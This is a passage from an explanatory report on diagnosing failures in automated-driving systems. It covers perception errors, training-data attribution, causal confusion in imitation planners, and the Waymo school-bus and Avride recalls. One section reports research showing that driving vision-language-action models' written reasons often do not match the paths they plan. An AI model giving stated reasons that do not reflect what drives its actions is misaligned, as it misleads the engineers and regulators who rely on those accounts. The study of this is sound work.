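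Such experiments can identify scene conditions, alone or in combination, that make a given network fail, but they do not explain why the network performs poorly on a partly hidden sign. The results may also not fully apply to a missed pedestrian, since a stop sign has a fixed shape and does not move. Vassilev and colleagues used the dry stopping distance even in rain, although their formula gives about 51 metres on wet asphalt, so the test understated the danger of the rainy scenes. Their few trials with a real car showed similar deterioration but were too limited to confirm the numbers.

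The same approach can test the software's settings as well as the scene. According to *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), a tool called ROCAS narrows down causes by rerunning a scenario many times with altered physical and software parameters. For the missed pedestrian, such a search might vary the threshold and the tracking rule. Engineers would need a replayable simulation of the scene and would have to check that the simulated pedestrian produces the same pattern of scores as the real one did.

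### Effects of perception errors on driving

Some researchers leave open why perception errors arise and ask what the errors do to the car. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposed replacing the sensors and the perception software in a simulator with a model of their errors, because simulating the physics of the sensors was too slow. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, developed the idea further. Let W be the true set of objects around the car and E the error in perceiving them. A perception error model takes W from the simulator and produces an approximation of the perceived world,

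W′ = W + E,

where the "sum" can include missing objects, wrong classes and shifted positions. The driving software then responds to W′ as if it were the truth.

Piazzoni and colleagues fitted such models to nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and connected them to Apollo, an open-source driving system. They compared a camera, a lidar and a combination of the two in three urban scenarios. They tested the errors together with the driving software because standard accuracy scores, like average loss, do not show which errors are dangerous. Some planners may tolerate false alarms much better than others.

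Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, inserted errors deliberately instead of fitting them to data. In their simulation, a car has to find a gap and cross a street on which five vehicles have the right of way. They ran it 8,695 times with only ordinary sensor noise, and 9,661 times with one of six kinds of error added. A little over 1 per cent of the runs with only sensor noise ended in a collision. The table gives the odds of a collision relative to those runs.

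| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to no injection |
|---|---|
| A vehicle goes undetected | 5.2 |
| Part of the field of view is blind | 4.9 |
| Positions are rotated | 2.5 |
| A non-existent vehicle appears | 2.2 |
| Information arrives late | 1.8 |
| Distances are wrong by a constant proportion | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

Missed vehicles were among the most dangerous errors in this test. The ratios depend on the researchers' settings, which do not reflect how often real systems make these errors. In half of the settings, a single random draw at the start of each run decided whether the error would occur, with a probability of 1 to 50 per cent. Most of those runs therefore contained no additional error, so the ratios understate the danger of an error that does occur. The simulation also used a simple controller, one intersection and no pedestrians.

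Error models and error injection can identify a perception error as the cause of a collision. In the dusk example, engineers could add the undetected man to the planner's input data and see whether the car would have stopped. This would show whether the missed detection mattered, but not whether the light, the labels or the loss function caused it.

For some purposes, the causes don't need to be separated. In *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed a controller that follows another car despite unreliable perception. They represent sensor failures, occlusions and algorithm failures as a single random process that switches between states, such as seeing the car ahead and not seeing it. From the switching probabilities, they can calculate whether the error in following distance stays within bounds on average. If the system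 has a 1 in 50 chance of detecting the car again in each image after losing it, the gaps in detection last 50 images on average, and the controller has to cope with them whatever their cause. Because the model doesn't distinguish between causes, it can't help an engineer who wants to make the gaps rarer decide whether to clean the lens or retrain the network.

### Counterfactual fault diagnosis

In *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025) try to distinguish the causes of a perception error while the robot is operating. They list possible faults and predict how each would affect the results of certain reliability tests, such as a count of the distinctive points the software can find in an image. They treat each fault as an intervention, which means they set it from outside in the model rather than observe it.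 The system then compares the actual test results with the predictions and updates the probability of each fault.

An automated vehicle can also choose an action that makes the possible causes easier to tell apart. Suppose a car's camera finds few distinctive points, and a dirty lens and poor light are equally likely causes. The car switches on its main beam. The probability that the count stays low is 0.9 if the lens is dirty, but only 0.2 if the light is poor. If the count stays low, the probability of a dirty lens rises from 50 per cent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82 per cent. Han and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated space robot, which turned itself to distinguish sensor damage from a poor view and from rapid changes in the scene.

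The method can identify a physical fault or a difficult condition if engineers have listed it and measured its effects in controlled experiments. It also assumes that only one fault is present at a time. That assumption fails in the case of the man at dusk, because the combination of poor light and occlusion caused most of the difficulty. Engineers could list "dusk with occlusion" as a separate fault, but then they would need experiments for every combination they wanted to recognise.

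### Tracing an error to training images

Unlike these methods, training-data attribution addresses the connection between the missed pedestrian and what the network learned. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) states the counterfactual as how a prediction would change if a particular training example were altered or removed. The direct test is to retrain without that example, but testing every image in a set of a million would take a million training runs.

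Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. For each training image z, the engineers calculate the gradient g(z), which shows how the loss on that image changes with every weight. They do the same for the image of the missed man, x. If the network learned from m images, removing z changes the loss on x by approximately

(1/m) × g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z),

where H describes the curvature of the average training loss. A positive result means that z was helping the network to recognise the man, and a negative one that it was making recognition worse. If annotators had overlooked half-hidden people in some of the images, those images might turn up with large negative values, and someone could check them.

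The estimate is exact only for very small changes to an example's weight in training. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, report that it is often imprecise and tends to underestimate the effect of removing examples, especially when a model has at least about as many parameters as training examples. They found this even for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Their corrected version predicted the effects considerably better on a range of real data sets. Newer methods follow the training run step by step, but *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) shows that they go wrong if their formula does not match the actual training, such as the rule for updating the model's weights. Rounding errors and small variations between runs on graphics processors add errors that better formulas generally cannot remove.

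Chance in training is a more basic problem, because the effect of removing an image may differ from one run to the next. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore ask how the data affect the whole distribution of results over many training runs. Some examples change that distribution drastically without necessarily changing its average. This could matter a great deal for safety. If the score for the man used to stay close to 0.6, and a group of images makes it vary between 0.3 and 0.9 with the same average, those images have made a miss more likely.

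Attribution methods can identify training examples that probably contributed to an error, including wrongly labelled ones. They are less suited to showing that the training data had too few images of half-hidden people at dusk, which engineers may suspect first, because they can only rank images that are already in the data. Engineers have to obtain more such images first. They can then estimate the effect of adding them or, better, retrain several networks with them and count the misses.

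### Human drivers and ordinary software

Human error is also hard to explain. A sober driver may look straight at a motorcyclist and pull out anyway, and no one can trace the mistake through the driver's brain. Investigators of the Tempe crash established that the operator had been looking down towards her phone, but they could not rerun the drive without the phone. A network is easier to study in this respect, because engineers can give it the same images as often as they like, brighten them or erase a parked car, and see how its scores change.

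Knowing the cause matters more for a network than for a human driver, though. Every car in a fleet uses the same network and will tend to miss the same kinds of pedestrian until someone changes it, whereas a driver's lapse affects the people near one car and the next driver may not repeat it. Society has also had more than a century to learn how often and when human drivers fail, and can use that knowledge to set speed limits and drink-driving laws without understanding individual lapses.

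Ordinary software is a closer comparison. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* cites a study by Garcia and colleagues, who sorted 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system, into 13 root causes. It also reports that Timperley and colleagues examined 221 bugs in seven robotic systems and found that failures often involved several components even when the fix was confined to one file. Tracing a failure through a conventional program can therefore be difficult too. The 221 bugs are a favourable sample, because the collection preserves each one as it was just before its fix and so excludes bugs that nobody managed to fix.

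But in those cases the search ended at a file. Another engineer could compare the old and new versions and know that no other file had changed. Of the ten candidates for the missed pedestrian, the threshold and the tracking rule can be corrected this way. The camera is ordinary hardware, and dusk and the parked car would also make the man harder for a human driver to see. The remaining five come from machine learning: the training examples, labels, loss function, architecture and random seed. Engineers can measure how much a change to one of these raises the chance of detecting the man, but they have no corrected line to show a reviewer.

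## Tracing failures in learned planners and end-to-end driving

Anyone who watches the recording can see the man at dusk and say what the perception system should have reported. A planner's mistakes are often harder to recognise. For example, a car that comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow street can wait until the street widens, or overtake immediately if there is room. Careful drivers do both, but a recording of one driver shows only one of these choices.

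Developers who train a planner on human driving treat the recorded path as the correct answer. This can produce dangerous plans where good drivers choose different paths. If a box lies in the middle of a wide one-way street, half the drivers may pass it on the left and half on the right. The path with the smallest average squared distance from all their paths runs straight through the box. Planners can avoid this by proposing several paths with a probability for each, but a test still compares them with the one path a driver happened to take.

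The recorded path also doesn't show why the driver took it. *CausalDrive* (2026) separates a driver's intention (where the car should go) from the driving style (how it gets there), and points out that different combinations can produce similar paths. A driver who slows down before a junction may be about to turn, or may just be cautious. If a planner trained on such recordings slows down in the wrong place, engineers have no label showing which of the two it learned.

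### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, engineers feed recorded sensor data to the planner and compare its planned path with the path the human drove. The planner's decisions don't affect its later inputs, which come from the same recording of the human driving. In a closed-loop test, the planner's decisions move the car, either in a simulator or on a road, and so affect what the sensors pick up afterwards.

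Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat, but distance from the human's path is a crude measure of quality. *CorrectAD* reports tests in which UniAD, an end-to-end research model, planned paths that were on average 1.03 metres from the recorded ones. An error of that size is usually harmless if it puts the car further along the lane, but an error to the side can put it in front of oncoming traffic.

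Open-loop tests also cannot show how errors compound. Let ε be the probability that a planner makes a wrong decision at any one step, in situations like those in its training data. Over T steps, an open-loop test will find εT wrong decisions on average. In closed loop, the first wrong decision may take the car somewhere the recorded drivers never went, such as halfway across a lane marking. The planner has no examples to follow there, and in the worst case all its later decisions are wrong too. The expected number of wrong decisions is then about

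εT² / 2,

as long as εT is small. With ten decisions a second and ε = 0.001, a ten-second drive contains 0.1 wrong decisions on average in open loop and about 5 in closed loop. For a twenty-second drive, the numbers are 0.2 and about 19. Real planners usually do better than this, because their developers include examples of recovery from small mistakes. But good drivers seldom need to recover, so ordinary recordings contain few such examples.

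Compounding makes it harder to trace a failure to its cause. The decision that led to a crash may have come many seconds earlier, and the last decision before the impact may have been the best one still available. Engineers could check the detection threshold in the dusk example by replaying recorded data, but they cannot check a new planner this way, because the recording stops being valid as soon as the new planner would have driven differently. They need a simulator in which other road users respond to the car, and they must check whether those responses are realistic. Some tests fall between replay and this kind of simulation. *CorrectAD* calls its NAVSIM benchmark result closed-loop, although NAVSIM's developers call their simulation "non-reactive", meaning that the other road users do not respond to the car.

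### Causal confusion

A planner that imitates people can also learn to respond to the wrong thing, a problem De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine drew attention to in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the standard example, in which the training images show both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The planner may learn to brake whenever the light is already on, instead of braking for hazards on the road. The hazard is a confounder because it makes the driver brake, which turns on the light.

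A planner that brakes only when the dashboard brake light is on can score well in an open-loop test and still be useless. In an invented recording, a driver makes ten decisions a second for a minute and brakes once, for three seconds. The light shows whether the driver was braking one step earlier, so the planner starts and stops braking one step late. It agrees with the driver in 598 of 600 steps, or 99.7 per cent. In closed loop it never brakes, because the light stays off until something else applies the brakes. Covering the dashboard would remove information from the planner but might well make it safer.

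This can happen even if the planner never sees the dashboard. Planners often receive the car's recent speed and positions, which contain much the same information, because a car that has been slowing down will probably slow down further. A planner can also score well on common test data by continuing the car's current motion. *CorrectAD* cites a count showing that 73.9 per cent of the nuScenes data on which it tested UniAD consists of driving straight ahead.

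*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists several remedies. For example, training for ChauffeurNet, an early imitation planner, randomly withheld the car's past motion so that the planner could not rely on it. RAD, a later system, trained its planner by trial and error in a closed-loop simulator, where a planner that never brakes soon crashes. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still describes such shortcuts as an open challenge for end-to-end driving.

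### The missing interface in end-to-end models

When a car with separate perception, prediction and planning stages crashes, engineers can compare the list of objects that perception passed on with what was on the road. If a pedestrian is missing from the list, they investigate perception. If she is listed in the right place but the planned path runs through her, they investigate prediction and planning. The NTSB could do this for the Tempe crash because the stages of Uber's system exchanged this kind of information and the car recorded it.

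An end-to-end driving model may have no such list. If it drives towards a pedestrian, engineers cannot look up whether it failed to recognise her, predicted that she would stop, or had learned from its training recordings that cars keep going in such places. The error models and error injection described earlier do not work either, because they alter the list before it reaches the planner.

Many end-to-end models, including UniAD, also output a list of detected objects. *CorrectAD* uses UniAD's detections when looking for the cause of a collision. But the part of the model that plans the path may use internal values that never appear in the list. A listed pedestrian may therefore have no effect on the path, while an unlisted one may still change it. Engineers have to check this by experiment, for instance by erasing a pedestrian from the camera images and seeing whether the planned path changes.

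Developers accept this loss because a list of objects discards details that may matter, such as whether a pedestrian has looked up from her phone, and any mistake in the list passes to the next stage. An end-to-end model can learn which details to keep. It may therefore drive better than a system with separate stages but be harder to diagnose when it fails.

### Collision labels from another model

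*CorrectAD* uses a second AI model's judgment in place of the missing diagnosis. The researchers, from Westlake University and the car maker Li Auto, wanted to automate the work of the product manager who studies a planner's failures and decides what new training data to collect. They show GPT-4o, a general-purpose vision-language model, six camera views of a scene and the planner's outputs, then ask whether the foreground, the background or the weather caused the collision, and how confident it is. If its confidence in a category exceeds 0.8, they ask for a specific cause, such as poor visibility. Further prompts turn this cause into a description of the training data needed, and a video generator creates matching scenes.

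The three categories come from a small sample of 27 failures, for which experts wrote explanations and voted for the best ones. Software grouped 32 keywords from these explanations into three clusters, and GPT-4o named the clusters. The validation compared the wording of GPT-4o's diagnoses with that of the experts' explanations. The wording was closer when GPT-4o first chose a category than when it answered in a single step. This shows that the model's explanations resemble the experts', but neither the experts nor the model changed anything in a scene to see whether the collision would still occur.

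An example from the paper shows that a model's explanation can agree with the expert's and still be wrong. For one rainy scene, the expert and both versions of the model give a slippery road as the cause of the collision. But the researchers calculate collisions in this dataset by assuming that the car follows its planned path exactly and checking whether that path comes too close to another object. The calculation ignores tyre grip, so a slippery road cannot have caused the collision. Rain may have obscured the camera images, which would require a different remedy.

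Retraining offers a more practical test of the labels. UniAD's collision rate was 0.31 per cent after retraining with generated videos but without the agent's analysis, and 0.19 per cent with both. The diagnoses therefore seem to help in choosing training data, but they could do so without being correct. For example, a request for rainy scenes might help because those scenes also contain dense traffic. The number of failures is also small. Over three rounds of retraining, the failures in one validation set fell from 22 to 14, of which 4 were new. It is hard to see how this net reduction of 36 per cent supports the paper's claim to have corrected 62.5 per cent of failures.

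### Stated reasons and planned paths

Some recent end-to-end models, called vision-language-action models, generate text about the scene, such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk", and then a path. If the text described what produced the path, engineers could use it to diagnose failures in place of the lost interface between perception and planning. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, points out that generating a path after reasoning does not show that the reasoning caused the path.

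*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao et al., 2026) tested whether such models can tell which objects matter. In one example, a car approaches a junction with a green light, a pedestrian waiting by the crosswalk and a parked car at the side. The light is "active" because the car proceeds in response to it. The pedestrian is "dormant" because she would affect the car only if she stepped out. The parked car is a "distractor" with no effect. Ten driving models and three general-purpose models answered 7,285 questions about such relations. The best, a general-purpose model, answered 70.6 per cent correctly, compared with 45.8 per cent for guessing. Training for driving seems to have made the answers worse. Four driving models built on the same base models as the general-purpose ones scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower. The driving models also tended to attribute effects to distractors.

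Models that answered more questions correctly did not plan much more accurate paths either. Across the thirteen models, the correlation between correct answers and planned-path error was only −0.1, but with so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5.

Changing the text and observing the path is a more direct test. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four models. They deleted the generated text, or rewrote it so that it announced a different decision, and measured how far the path moved. From this they subtracted the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras. Separately, they checked how often the unedited path ended on the side, left or right, that the text had announced.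 These are the results for the three models they tested on the same set of 349 driving events:

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked | Path ended on announced side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's text and path usually agree, yet rewriting the decision in the text moves the path less than deleting the text does. The likely explanation is a confounder, the driving instruction that the model also receives. An instruction to turn left could produce both the words "turn left" and a path to the left. In the fourth model, ORION, reversing the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase.

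Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Its path responds to the meaning of the text more than any other model's does, but the side announced in the text predicts the side the path takes no better than chance. The measurement may partly explain this, because the text often announces a slight move around an obstacle, and a bend in the road could easily carry the end of the path to the other side. The 0.64 metres is also less negligible than it looks, since blanking every camera moved the end of the path by only about 2.1 metres. Chembu and colleagues found that replacing this model's reasoning left its path unchanged, but they tested only one scene.

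Manalu and colleagues also erased objects named as reasons in the models' text, such as a stopped truck, and ran the models again. The new text never referred to the erased object as if it were still there, but the new path did not always match the manoeuvre described in the new text. An investigator who finds "slowing for the pedestrian" in a car's log therefore has a hypothesis to test.

Developers could try to train models whose written reasoning matches the path they plan. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes one attempt, which rewards a model for faithful reasoning as well as for an accurate path. Another AI model judges faithfulness, so that model needs to be validated too.

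### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car without a safety driver struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during school drop-off. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. By Waymo's account, which *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California* quotes, the car detected the child "as soon as they began to emerge" and braked from about 17 miles an hour to less than 6 before the impact. If this is right, perception and emergency braking both worked, and the question is whether the planner should have chosen a lower speed before the child appeared.

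Waymo compared its car with a model of a human driver. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) quotes the company's claim that a fully attentive person "in this same situation" would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so an impact at 6 miles an hour has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14, which is a large benefit if the model is accurate.

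The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation. According to HotHardware's *Waymo Robotaxi Hits Child Near School, Triggering Federal Probe*, the agency wanted to know whether the car had exercised "appropriate caution" near a school, where there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles.

Waymo and NHTSA were considering different counterfactuals. Waymo's comparison changes the driver at the moment the child appears and seems to leave the approach speed as it was, while NHTSA's question is about the approach speed. If the car had braked equally hard over the same distance, it would have stopped before reaching the child from any speed below about 16 miles an hour, only about 1 mile an hour slower than it was going (√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9). Waymo may therefore be right that its car reacted better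 than a person would have, but the car may still have been going too fast.

No recording contains the correct speed for that street, and engineers can calculate one only after deciding how suddenly a child might appear. If a car's brakes take effect after 0.3 seconds and then slow it by 7 metres per second squared, it can stop from 16 miles an hour for a child who appears 6 metres ahead, but only from about 13 for a child who appears 4 metres ahead. Choosing between 4 and 6 metres is a decision about acceptable risk. Nolte and colleagues described this gap in the specification using the example of a pedestrian hidden between parked cars. Imitating human drivers would not fill it, because many of them also drive past schools too fast.

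### The Avride recall

NHTSA's investigation of Avride, a start-up whose cars carry Uber passengers in Dallas, also concerned how the cars drove. NHTSA opened it on 6 May 2026 after 16 reported crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which caused an injury. In its summary, the agency links each crash to the system's competence at one or more driving behaviours, such as changing lanes. *Avride Autonomous Vehicle Crashes Investigated by Feds* describes videos the investigators watched, in which some cars changed lanes into other vehicles, some did not slow down for vehicles ahead, and some hit stationary objects partly blocking their way. Insurance Journal (2026) reports NHTSA's view that the crashes may indicate excessive assertiveness and insufficient competence. Avride replied that a trained safety operator was on board every time, most of the cars were moving slowly, and other road users triggered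 many of the incidents.

In August, Avride recalled 223 of its driving systems. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059*, the company says the system may carry out "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence" in some scenarios. The report form has fields for the defective component's name and part number, since regulators designed the procedure for parts such as brakes and airbags.

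"Insufficient competence" is a reasonable basis for a recall, since the public needs protection from a car that changes lanes into other vehicles, whatever the cause. But in a fault tree it would be the top event. A car can make an inaccurate lane change because it did not detect the vehicle alongside, expected that vehicle to slow down, or accepted too small a gap. Avride's phrase fits all three causes, though the company's engineers may know which one applied. Each cause needs a different correction.

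The recall covers every software version before RC-01-05, according to NHTSA (2026). An inspector can check that a car is running RC-01-05, just as they can check that a mechanic has replaced a defective brake hose. But to find out whether the car still changes lanes into other vehicles, someone has to choose scenarios and test it in them.

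## How to tell that a defect has been fixed: Waymo and stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. All 50 states require drivers to stop for these signals, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. Few requirements for an ADS are as clear, and a video usually shows whether a car has met this one. Waymo's cars have broken the rule repeatedly, and the company's attempts to fix the problem test the fifth assumption of fault analysis, that removing the cause removes the failure. Recalls depend on this assumption, because the manufacturer identifies a defect and a remedy and expects the remedy to end the failures.

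### The defect and the recall

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. A media report led NHTSA to open a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA wrote that the fleet drove about two million miles a week and that similar incidents had likely happened before.

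In Austin, every school bus carries cameras that record passing cars. In a letter of 20 November, the school district, Austin ISD, said it had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the school year began in August, an average of 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. But Waymo did not finish installing the update until 17 November, so those five violations do not show that the update failed.

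Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December and covering 3,067 vehicles, attributes the defect to a software release of 20 August that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software already had features to keep the cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. After the release, it sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way. With the recall update, the need to clear the way no longer outweighs the requirement to stay stopped.

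The old features and the new prediction method together caused the violations, so engineers could have prevented them by changing either one. As Waymo describes the fix, a car may still wrongly conclude that it is in the way, but this error should no longer make it move off. The report does not say whether the new prediction method involved retraining a model, so the case is not clear evidence about machine learning.

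Fault analysis is meant to produce this kind of diagnosis, but this one explains only some of the violations. Waymo's engineers found the cause while studying "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, which implies that some cars had done so before. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations from May 2025 to January 2026. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had issued 20 by 1 December, so at least eight were not on Waymo's list. If those eight had other causes, a perfect remedy for this defect would have lowered Austin's rate only from 1.5 to about 0.6 violations a week.

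### Violations after the update

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported on 5 December that Waymo believed its recent fixes were sufficient. By then, Austin's schools had been open for only about nine days since the last car was updated, assuming they closed for the week of Thanksgiving. On 1 December, after that update, a Waymo car passed a bus whose signals had been on for nearly a minute, according to the school district's police chief in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

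FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports more violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the district's count to 24. The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January and lists another violation on 14 January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes one on 25 March.

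Austin therefore had at least six violations in the roughly five and a half school weeks between the end of the rollout and mid-January. One would expect about eight if the update had changed nothing, and about three if it had completely removed the cause Waymo found but no other. Six is compatible with both possibilities, so this count doesn't distinguish between them.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles and replaces the earlier evaluation. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents it has identified happened after the remedy was complete, and that the agency wants to establish whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query is not a finding that the remedy failed, and it could end with or without NHTSA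 demanding a new or wider recall.

*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential. Austin's public figures show 19 violations by 20 November 2025 and only about seven reported later, so they alone would not put most incidents after the remedy. Either NHTSA knows of later incidents that have not become public, or its count leaves out many of the earlier ones.

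Even if most of the incidents happened after the remedy, it could have greatly reduced their rate. The affected software was in wide use for about two months, and Waymo's published totals suggest that the fleet has driven roughly ten times as far in the year since. Suppose there were 10 incidents in those two months and 15 in the following year. Then 60 per cent of the incidents would have come after the remedy, although the rate per mile would have fallen by 85 per cent. Miles are a poor measure here, because a car that drives at night or in July meets few school buses. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is a better measure.

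### The event of 12 January

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the best-documented violation after the update. It happened on East Oltorf Street in Austin just before 8 a.m., in daylight and on a dry road. A bus with flashing red lights and two extended stop arms was picking up children. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

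The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent, a person who can advise the car from a distance. A fourth human driver passed the bus. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, followed by a fifth human driver. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and the facts it has reported are consistent with at least four explanations.

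| Account | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The car was unsure whether the signals were active | Train the network on more bus lights and stop arms |
| Human error | The agent misjudged the scene | Train agents better, or have a second agent check the answer |
| Design of the query | One yes-or-no question covered two facts | Ask about the bus and its signals separately, and allow "unsure" |
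| Rule for resuming | A single "No" was enough to release the car | Keep the car stopped until its own sensors also show the signals are off |

Around that time, Waymo collected data with the school district on "various light patterns and conditions". This gives the perception account some support, because it suggests that Waymo's engineers thought the cars had trouble recognizing the signals. But the car did stop, so it had detected enough to respond cautiously.

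The wrong answer looks like human error, but that is hard to judge without knowing what the agent saw. If the agent saw a still image taken between two flashes, the lights would have looked dark. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was a school bus with its signals off.

As with the pedestrian missed at dusk, each of these changes might have prevented the violation, but some would prevent more kinds of failure than others. Better training for agents helps only when an agent would otherwise have been wrong, while a stricter rule for resuming protects against a wrong answer whatever its cause. However, the stricter rule would also make cars wait behind parked buses and block the road more often. Waymo had written its rule about priority vehicles to avoid this kind of obstruction.

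Even small error rates could produce violations this often. Waymo says its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. Suppose they meet 5,000 stopped buses with active signals each week, send an agent a question about 1 in 100 of them, and get a wrong "No" to 1 in 50 of those questions. That makes 50 questions and one violation a week. These numbers are invented, and the agent's error rate may well be higher for the buses that the car cannot classify reliably, because the agent and the car depend on the same cameras.

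Nothing in the NTSB's account involves the rule about priority vehicles. If that rule played no part, the recall remedy could have worked as Waymo intended and the car would still have passed the bus. In a fault tree with "car passes a stopped school bus" at the top, the recall removed one branch under an OR gate, and the event of 12 January followed another. NHTSA had asked about this other branch on 3 December, when it requested Waymo's criteria for letting a car pass a stopped bus and an explanation of how the company changes its remote assistance interface.

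### Testing the remedy

The most direct test of a remedy is to reproduce the failure with the old software and then run the new software in the same situation. This can show that the diagnosed mechanism no longer operates, but it cannot reveal other mechanisms that lead to the same violation. In its recall report, Waymo states only that validation was successful.

Staged tests can also include too few encounters to reliably reveal a rare defect. In early December, Austin ISD lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours, and Waymo brought two cars. The district's transport director says in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that "another two or three violations" followed. That is unsurprising after such a short test. Even if each car had passed a bus every minute, they would have made only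 480 passes. At the invented example's rate of one violation in 5,000 encounters, the chance of seeing any violations would be about 9 per cent.

The remaining test is time on the road without a violation. By the same calculation as for miles without a death, a fleet needs 3/r weeks without a violation to show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below r a week. For Austin's original rate of 1.5 a week, this gives:

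| Claim about the rate in Austin | Bound per school week | School weeks without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than before | 1.5 | 2 |
| Less than a tenth of what it was | 0.15 | 20 |
| Less than a hundredth of what it was | 0.015 | 200 |

Two weeks without a violation are therefore enough to show some improvement, but 200 school weeks are more than five school years. One violation raises the 20 weeks to about 32. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, but a new release can change the rate, either through retraining or by exposing a problem in previously harmless features, as happened in August 2025. Engineers therefore need to repeat the school bus tests for every release.

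### No citations since March

Waymo responded to the recall query that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo made that statement in November, about 32 weeks after the violation of 25 March. Roughly 20 of those weeks were school weeks, excluding the summer holidays.

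Twenty weeks without a violation would still be strong evidence that the rate has fallen. At the rate of autumn 2025, Austin alone would have recorded about 30 violations in that time. If citations capture every violation, the rate there is now very probably less than a tenth of what it was. Starting the count just after the last known violation does not weaken this evidence, because at a constant rate, 20 weeks without a violation up to November are equally unlikely whatever happened in March.

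But a violation goes through several checks before it leads to a citation. In Austin, software first picks out possible violations from the bus cameras' footage. Staff at BusPatrol, the camera company, discard the doubtful cases, and the school district's police decide which of the rest are offences and mail a citation to the car's owner. This process may miss some violations, and citations for recent ones may not have reached the owner yet. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, but a district without cameras depends on someone reporting the car.

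Missed violations matter less if the same proportion goes uncited before and after the remedy. If half go uncited in both periods, the measured percentage reduction is still correct, although the actual rate is twice the measured rate. The comparison is misleading if detection has changed, or if Waymo has expanded mainly into places with fewer cameras.

Waymo does not need to rely on citations. The first event it later traced to the defect happened on 22 September 2025. Waymo found it through its own monitoring, and it did not result in a citation. The company could presumably count every stopped school bus its cars have met since March, and every one they passed, by city and software release. Those counts would be much stronger evidence of whether the defect has been fixed than the absence of citations.

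### Waymo and human drivers

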